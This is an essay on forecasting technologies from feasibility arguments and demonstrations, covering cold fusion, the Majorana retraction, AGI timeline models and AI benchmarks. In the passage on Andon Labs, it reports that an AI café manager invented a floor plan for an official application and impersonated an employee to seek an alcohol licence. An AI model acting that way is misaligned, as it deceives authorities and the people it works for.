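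Waymo has not clearly met Brooks's own standard of proof, profit. It was still raising billions of dollars from investors in 2026. In California, its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Someone who forecast paid driverless rides by 2021 was right, but would have been wrong to forecast a profitable driverless taxi business by then.

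### Cold fusion and replication

All of this assumes that the demonstration was real. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature in a glass jar. They had passed a current between platinum and palladium electrodes in heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen. They said the jar gave off about four times as much energy in heat as they put in as electricity, and that they had detected neutrons.

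Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask* reports that the news came out in two business newspapers and a press conference before any journal had published the experiment. Other scientists rushed to repeat it, and some worked out the size of the jar from newspaper photographs. Groups in several countries reported neutrons or other particles, usually in irregular bursts, but hundreds of other attempts failed. Nathan Lewis's team at the California Institute of Technology tried several kinds of palladium and several solutions and saw no sign of fusion after weeks of measurements, according to the American Physical Society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989).

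Scientists had a strong reason to doubt the demonstration even before the replications failed. Ordinary deuterium fusion releases nearly a trillion neutrons a second for each watt of heat, so a few watts would have given anyone beside the jar a fatal dose within an hour. A US Department of Energy panel found that the reported neutrons were about a trillion times too few to explain the heat. Pons and Fleischmann attributed most of the heat to an unknown nuclear process, so their demonstration depended on new physics as well as a correct measurement.

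Bayes' rule shows why replication matters for a surprising claim. Suppose a forecaster gives an effect a 1% chance of being real. Suppose also that a laboratory looking for the effect will report it 90% of the time if it is real and 5% of the time, by mistake, if it is not. One positive report raises the probability to 15%, a second from an independent laboratory to 77%, and a third to 98%. If the second laboratory instead finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2%.

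The reports have to be independent, because two laboratories that make the same mistake with the same kind of instrument provide little more evidence than one. The forecaster must also count the failures. If 200 laboratories look for an effect that does not exist and 5% mistakenly find it, ten will report success. A newspaper that listed only those ten would make the evidence look overwhelming.

The panel concluded in November 1989 that the evidence for a new nuclear process was not persuasive. At the urging of its co-chairman, the physicist Norman Ramsey, it added that it could not categorically disprove every claim, partly because even supporters said the experiments did not work consistently. That uncertainty was scientifically reasonable, but it did little to help supporters of a new energy source, because a power plant has to work on demand.

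Thirty years later, researchers at several institutions tried again with better methods and reported no evidence of the effect (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, 2019). In 2025, Berlinguette's laboratory at the University of British Columbia found that loading palladium with deuterium by electrolysis increases the rate of fusion when a beam of fast deuterium ions hits the metal. The laboratory's bench-top machine includes a particle accelerator (University of British Columbia, *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates*, 2025), so the fusion did not come from electrolysis alone. The machine also uses far more energy than it produces (Physics World, *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target*, 2025).

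### The Majorana result

In 2018 a team led from Delft University of Technology reported strong evidence for Majorana modes, unusual electron states that theorists expected at the ends of a very thin wire attached to a superconductor. Microsoft supported the research because it hoped to use these states to build qubits that naturally resist errors. Theory predicted that the wire's electrical conductance would settle at exactly 2e²/h, where e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant. The conductance was also expected to stay at that value when the researchers slightly changed the magnetic field or either of two control voltages.

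The paper showed such a plateau, but two former members of the research group, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, found that the published graphs did not match the raw data. Four outside physicists (Brouwer, Ensslin and colleagues) then examined the measurements. They found no fabrication and concluded in *Nature paper “Quantized Majorana conductance” Report from independent experts* that the researchers had fooled themselves.

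The researchers had made more than 60 devices, measured 11 of them closely and found two that behaved as they hoped. They then adjusted the controls until the conductance was near the predicted value, 2e²/h, and looked for a plateau there, so any plateau they found would be near that value. For one graph, they chose the only one of five similar sets of measurements in which the conductance returned to that value after falling. The return, probably caused by a stray electric charge moving inside the device, made the graph look flatter than the typical data.

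Zhang, Liu and colleagues had also calibrated their equipment incorrectly. In *Retraction Note* (2021), which withdrew the paper, they reported that correcting the calibration moved the plateau to 8% above the predicted value. The error is revealing because they had wrongly believed that the plateau matched the prediction.

Choosing the best of many devices can easily produce a false success. Suppose each device has a 5% chance of showing a convincing pattern by accident. Among 11 devices, the chance that at least one does is 43%, and that at least two do is 10%. The real risk was higher, since the researchers could also choose among many settings on each device. A forecaster should ask how many attempts came before a demonstration and whether the team had set its standard of success in advance.

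The university found that the paper's first author, Hao Zhang, and corresponding author, Leo Kouwenhoven, had been negligent but had not violated scientific integrity, according to myScience's *Negligence in Nature article on Quantized Majorana conductance*. In 2022 researchers retracted another Nature paper on related devices, and Retraction Watch's *Authors retract second Majorana paper from Nature* (2022) quotes Mourik's view that it was part of a pattern. Neither retraction shows that Majorana qubits are impossible. Without the 2018 result, a forecaster should return to roughly the probability she gave Majorana qubits before that result, perhaps a little lower because so many devices failed.

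### Conditions that a product could not use

A real and repeatable demonstration can still depend on conditions that no customer would have. The laser shot that achieved ignition used far more electrical energy than the fusion released, and ZETA's neutrons, though real, came from a process that could never have produced useful power. A forecaster should list such conditions and ask which ones engineers can remove.

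The Wrights' first flights also depended on a favourable wind. It blew at more than 20 miles an hour and supplied well over half the airspeed the Flyer needed to take off from its rail. An airline could not have relied on such a wind, but a more powerful engine or a catapult could replace it, and the brothers were using a catapult by the next year. Waymo ran its early driverless tests in the dry climate around Phoenix and has since opened in Denver, where it snows. The wind and the dry weather made the demonstrations easier but were not essential to how the machines worked. By contrast, a longer Rocket Belt flight would have required another kind of machine.

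### The cost of waiting

A common objection to relying on demonstrations is that they may come too late for anyone to prepare. This was true of the atomic bomb, since the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the first nuclear test on 16 July 1945. Even after that, other governments were slow to adjust. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, at least three years before Western observers had thought possible, according to EBSCO's *Soviet Union Completes Its First Nuclear Power Plant*.

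The objection holds when preparing takes longer than the interval between the demonstration and the harm. For example, if a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years and replacing its encryption takes eight, it has to start 18 years before anyone can break the old system, because an attacker can copy the encrypted records now and decrypt them later. A hospital that waits until a quantum computer demonstrably breaks RSA-2048 will be too late to protect many of its records.

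For a power source, the objection is much weaker. A country that waits to see a working fusion plant before redesigning its grid will probably lose little, since Gross and colleagues found that electricity technologies took a median of 19 years to go from market introduction to widespread use. They worried instead that governments might count on undemonstrated technologies to cut emissions when existing ones could do so sooner.

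People who must prepare before the finished machine exists can often use an earlier demonstration as their signal. Fission was discovered more than six years before the first atomic bomb, and the first reactor ran more than two and a half years before it. For encryption, Google's 2024 demonstration that larger quantum error-correcting codes can reduce errors was a better time to act than the day someone breaks a key. Earlier signals will produce more false alarms, so acting on them makes most sense when preparing is a much smaller burden than being caught unprepared.

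## What do feasibility and demonstration say about AGI?

The field of AI began with a feasibility argument. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their proposal rested on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The conjecture has no date and could be true even if writing the descriptions took a thousand years. But the four also thought that ten scientists could make significant progress on at least one of the field's main problems in two months. McCarthy recalled in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than they had thought.

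### From "in principle" to "within twenty years"

Some of the first AI researchers soon made predictions with dates. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) looked up many of the original statements, including these.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
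| 1959 | I. J. Good | A really useful artificial brain in 13 to 30 years, if it comes within a century | Not by 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines capable of any work a man can do within 20 years | Not by 1980 |
| 1962 | Good | Machines take over the hardest problems of science around 1978 | Did not happen |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Not by the 1990s |
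| 1970 | Good | A machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take 10 years | Not by 2004 |
| 1970 | Minsky, as quoted in *Life* magazine | A machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years | Minsky denied saying it |

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good was unusually careful to separate feasibility from timing, as the formula for P(arrives by t) does. He put the chance that anyone would build an artificial brain within a century at better than even, and separately estimated how long it would take if somebody did. His range for the timing was far too narrow. By 1962 he was basing his date on evolution, which had taken billions of years to reach a small lizard but only about a million to shape humans. He thought this meant that the lizard was the hard part and the rest would mostly cost money. Between 1962 and 1970 his predicted date moved from 1978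 to 1994, or two years later for every year that passed.

The two most quoted forecasts are also the most doubtful evidence of what people believed. Simon's sentence about "any work that a man can do" (often dated to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book) comes from a passage where he expects people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. This argument is weaker than it seems, because people could keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines could do all of them. The case against the *Life* quotation is much stronger. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, other researchers accused the reporter of inventing quotations, and the article called Alan Turing "Ronald".

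Most early papers on AI contained no forecast of how fast the field would progress, and people who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. By any strict definition of AGI, the first two groups were wrong, so the largest group has the best record.

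Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but at a 1961 event he explained why it did not justify predicting a date. If the brain is a machine, he said, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it. But somebody would first have to describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could do, and the imitation might run very slowly. At the same event, Minsky offered to bet that a computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

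Muehlhauser guesses that if he had studied the question in the 1960s, he might have believed the optimists after a few hours but would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce after 40. He admits that hindsight makes this hard to judge. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Muehlhauser's collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all made by comparing the growth of computing power with the estimated power of the brain.

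### Getting a date from the brain

Two of the three came from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated how much computing the retina does, because it was the best-understood part of the brain, and scaled this up to about 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second for the whole brain. He then extended the trend in computer speeds and projected that supercomputers would match the brain by about 2010, which he took as the date for human-level AI.

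This method seems to tolerate large errors. In Yudkowsky (2021), *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary Moravec points out that a thousandfold error about the brain's computing power would shift the date by only ten years, because computers were improving so quickly. The hardware arrived in time, with Japan's Earth Simulator passing 10¹³ operations per second in 2002 (Yudkowsky gives the year as 2008). Human-level AI did not arrive with it, because nobody knew what program to run.

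Modern AI systems learn their programs from data, and training a system takes far more computing than running it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore estimated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She began with a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain and assumed that an AI would need ten times as much, because the designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. From the proportions of existing neural networks, she estimated that such an AI would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. This is slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. The training cost is then

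Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computing needed per second of thought at human speed, and P is the number of parameters. The number of training examples is K × P^α, with K and α estimated from theory and from experiments on existing networks. H, the horizon, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the system better or worse. H might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company.

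Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on H. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, that is about 30 million to 300 trillion years of experience at human speed. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

She gave 65% of the weight to three versions of this calculation and most of the rest to other comparisons. Epoch AI describes the other comparisons as the computing a brain does between birth and adulthood, the computing evolution has done since the first neurons, and a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. She then used trends in spending, chip prices and the efficiency of training methods to project when somebody could afford the training. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80%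 by 2100.

### How the 2052 forecast went wrong

By February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander thought her median was about 20 years too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he uses a 2025 review of how fast AI training had actually grown to trace most of the error to one input.

| | Growth per year assumed | Growth per year measured |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
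| Computing per training run | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Both together | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Time to grow a trillionfold | 22 years | 12 years |

A trillionfold increase would take a training run from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to the equivalent of 10³⁵, which is within Cotra's range. The higher growth rate brings that point forward by ten years. Cotra's median is later than the 22 years imply, partly because she expected growth to slow. About three-quarters of the error came from her forecast of how efficient training methods would become. She based it mainly on a study of six image-recognition programs, which found that the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She wrote that she had spent less time on this forecast than on any other main part of the model.

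Tom Davidson's later version of the model, published in 2023, gave 2043 because it allowed for AI speeding up AI research. With the measured growth rates, it gives 2030. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so Alexander can only compare an old forecast with newer ones. It is too early to say that 2052 was 20 years late. The evidence about growth rates is much firmer, and it shows how a single weak estimate can put a careful model off by decades.

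### Does the brain's computing power matter?

Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that the method could not work even with better numbers. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the available computing power, but nobody could graph the other two. The brain shows only how much computing power evolution's design needs, and engineers will use a different design.

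Yudkowsky draws an analogy with energy. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw the brain's 20 watts, because brains and chips use electricity so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can do billions of operations one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true, so a chip can use methods that a brain cannot. Yudkowsky made the same kind of mistake himself in 1999, when as a teenager he thought an AI capable of improving itself would most realistically arrive by 2020.

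Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, explores how cheap another design might be. A brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and that much computing would have cost roughly $10 million in 2019. Cotra gave this comparison only 5% of the weight, partly because several companies could have paid for such a training run and none had produced transformative AI. Byrnes replies that the companies couldn't have run an algorithm nobody had discovered. He also thinks a program could use less computing than the brain. For instance, a single line of code could replace a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

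Cotra's defenders answered Yudkowsky that her estimate should be treated as a rough upper limit. It is based on the cost of one expensive way of building AGI, and people may well find a cheaper way before anyone can afford that one. This is a good reply to the complaint that the first AGI will have a different design, but it works only if the expensive way would succeed. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond the level he expected of GPT-4.

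So far the evidence favours Cotra on this point. Astral Codex Ten reports that progress since 2020 has come mostly from more computing power and steady gains in efficiency, without as large a change of approach as Yudkowsky seemed to expect. Today's models are an imperfect test, because companies have added new training methods to the original design. Still, computing power has been a far better guide to AI's abilities than electricity use would have been.

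Yudkowsky was right about the date, though. Cotra's error came from her estimate of how quickly researchers learn to do more with the same computer, and Yudkowsky had said that this knowledge was much harder to chart than hardware. He also thought 2050 was too late because AGI could arrive through either existing methods or new ones. That reasoning was sound, even though the route that has advanced so far is the one he trusted less.

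### Why AGI looked further away than fusion

In the early 2020s a sceptic could make a simple case that fusion power would come before AGI. Physicists fully understood the laws that govern fusion and agreed that a tokamak could exceed breakeven, and governments were spending tens of billions of dollars to build one. AI researchers had no agreed theory of intelligence and no design that most of them expected to work, and their largest projects cost only tens of millions.

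| Premise | Early 2020s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI has no agreed theory | True | Still true |
| AGI has no agreed design | True | Still true, but existing designs have improved enormously |
| AI has a much smaller budget | True of single projects | False |

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin puts the industry's investment in AI at about $600 billion for 2026, about 27 times ITER's official cost of $22 billion. The second premise is still disputed. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

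The argument gave too much weight to theory. An agreed theory mainly raises the chance that a technology is feasible, and for fusion that chance was already close to 100%. Theory also didn't make a reactor easy to build, even though physicists have known Lawson's conditions since the 1950s. AI researchers could not calculate how hard AGI would be, which was a reason to forecast a wide range of dates, including early ones.

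AI researchers also found a partial substitute for theory. They measured how performance improved as they added data and computing power, and used those trends to plan larger systems without understanding in detail how the systems worked. The Wrights did something similar with their wind tunnel. Such experiments give results in days or weeks, much sooner than experiments on fusion machines do.

AI is also useful before it is finished. A model that can do only some office work can still earn money, which pays for a better model. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to Wiblin, and the company was probably charging more than twice what it cost to answer each request. An unfinished fusion reactor sells no electricity, so fusion researchers had to persuade governments to keep paying through decades without a product.

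AGI now looks more likely to arrive before commercial fusion than after it. Most current forecasts put AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, while Cowley expects a commercial fusion reactor around mid-century. Neither technology has arrived, so the sceptic could still be right that fusion will come first.

### What AI systems have demonstrated

People now debate less whether AGI is possible in principle because forecasters can measure what AI systems do. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

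The score rose 16-fold in 13 months, but it can't keep rising at that rate because it cannot exceed 100%. The best model also still falls short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten. Even so, the index is much better evidence about work than an examination, because its tasks came from people who wanted the results.

The best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers, rose from 2% in 2024 to about 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI systems have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, whose answers could not have leaked from a benchmark because nobody knew them.

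In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed tasks in its own research without help. Of the tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46% in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Employees choose which tasks to hand over, so a change in what they choose could explain part of the increase. A 46% success rate is too low for long projects without supervision. If a project needs five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent will complete it about 2% of the time.

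METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a person. The length that models could handle doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours, and METR was running out of tasks long enough to test them. Wiblin warns that these are mostly well-specified programming tasks, and that the people in the comparison had never seen the code. Someone who worked with it daily might need a tenth of the time.

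As a rule of thumb, METR expects a model with a 50% score to complete about a third of the tasks every time, a third some of the time and a third never. Repeated attempts help only with the middle third, so a 50% score would not justify dismissing all of a company's programmers.

These results are further along the ladder of claims than the National Ignition Facility's shot was for fusion, because a single AI model attempts mathematics, programming and office work. The model is more like a prototype of the whole machine than a test of one part, and it does some jobs well and others badly.

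### Forecasters who were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. A forecaster who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

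For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That did not happen, but about 15 months later Anthropic reported that its model was writing 80% of the company's own code. Amodei was wrong about the date, but his prediction only slightly exaggerated what later happened at one company, where conditions were very favourable.

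When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, many readers accused him of repeating company hype. He includes his own mistakes, such as his forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a figure they passed a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by his count the companies reached $100 billion in July.

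Other evidence suggests a smaller error. Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found the median about right on a test of AI research skills and on FrontierMath, where respondents expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median's largest errors were all underestimates, by 20 percentage points on a cybersecurity test and about 13 on simple computer use.

This is the opposite of fusion's record, in which nearly every promised date was too early. But the two records are hard to compare, because Todd scored forecasts of test results and revenue over a year or two, while the worst fusion forecasts were about complete power stations decades away. Early AI researchers who forecast the finished technology were also too optimistic. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that people have recently underestimated how fast AI's measured abilities improve. That doesn't show that people are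 expecting AGI too late, because the last tasks needed for AGI may be much harder to learn than the ones in the tests.

### The café in Stockholm

That possibility is the best current argument that AGI is still some way off. Wiblin calls it the problem of messy tasks. Companies can train a model intensively on programming and mathematics because a computer can check each answer and reward the model for getting it right. Most jobs give slower and vaguer feedback. A chief executive, for example, has to decide which problems to work on and may not learn for years whether a decision was good.

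By July 2026, AI models did much worse on tests that resembled whole jobs than on tests of separate tasks. On OpenAI's GDPval, which consists of well-defined assignments from 44 professions, graders preferred the human's answer to the best model's less than 5% of the time, although the graders were AI systems. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, the models finished with about $10,000. By the benchmark's own estimate, a good human player could make more than $60,000. On a new test of month-long office projects, the best model met every requirement about 3% of the time.

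Andon Labs went further and put AI models in charge of real businesses. An AI manager called Mona ran a café in Stockholm, where it hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also ordered 120 eggs that the kitchen wasn't equipped to cook, invented a floor plan for an official application, and twice impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of a San Francisco shop run by another AI manager fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in three months, mostly because of rent.

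These experiments are small, and most new cafés run by people fail too. The models were also improving; a few years earlier they could not have kept a café open for a week. Fable 5.2 came out four months after Wiblin recorded his account, and its score on the Remote Labor Index suggests that at least some of the models' weakness at real work is shrinking. But unlike a business, a freelance project comes with a client's instructions and an end date. Wiblin points out that there is no common scale for the two kinds of work, so nobody can say whether the gap between them is closing.

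A forecaster who wants an early signal of AGI should therefore watch for an AI that runs an ordinary business at a profit for a year or more, in competition with human managers. This would be a better signal than another high score in mathematics because it would demonstrate the ability that is most in doubt.

### Has AGI already arrived?

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine *Noema* that the leading language models already counted as AGI, because they could handle a huge range of subjects and tasks without being specifically trained for them. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that historians recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was primitive by later standards.

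They have a good case if "general" means only breadth. But the usual definition also requires an AI to match people's performance, and AI still falls short on 59% of freelance projects and struggles to run a café, so by that definition AGI has not arrived. Stricter definitions also require an AI to learn from as few examples as a person needs, which would put AGI further away.

The political scientist David Karpf (2026) thinks the vocabulary misleads people. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, he recalls an old saying that people call whatever computers can already do "machine learning" and whatever they cannot yet do "artificial intelligence". He argues that since about 2022 people have used "AI" for everything from spam filters to machines that do not exist, and that this helps the industry. He accepts that current AI is real but calls the promised future vaporware, meaning a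 product that is advertised but never delivered. His warning is useful because a working spam filter is not evidence about AGI. But the old usage was misleading too, because if people stop calling something AI as soon as it works, no demonstration could ever show that AI had arrived.

### The latest forecasts

Current forecasts depend heavily on which milestone is being forecast. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns the "automated coder" milestone, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A forecast on Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. An automated coder could arrive years before AI that can do that many jobs.

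In July 2026 Wiblin considered fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, about a year earlier than he had thought in January. He still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that existing trends were consistent with transformative AI arriving in one to four years, and that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against its coming soon. Saying that trends are consistent with one to four years is a weaker claim than forecasting it, since the same trends might also be consistent with ten.

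People in the industry who expect superintelligence in 2028 and those who think it is 15 to 25 years away mostly accept the same test results. According to Wiblin, they disagree about whether training on tasks with checkable answers will also improve AI at messy ones, and whether today's models lack some essential ability, such as learning quickly in unfamiliar situations. They also disagree about how many skills an AI needs before it can take over AI research, and how much faster that research would go if the chip supply stayed the same.

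Wiblin expects chip supply to matter more by about 2030. AI companies have been expanding partly by taking a growing share of the world's chip production, and they cannot do that for much longer. If progress slows as a result, the hazard rate for AGI could be higher in the next few years than in the early 2030s. A forecaster who saw no AGI by 2031 would then have reason to lengthen her estimate of the remaining wait.
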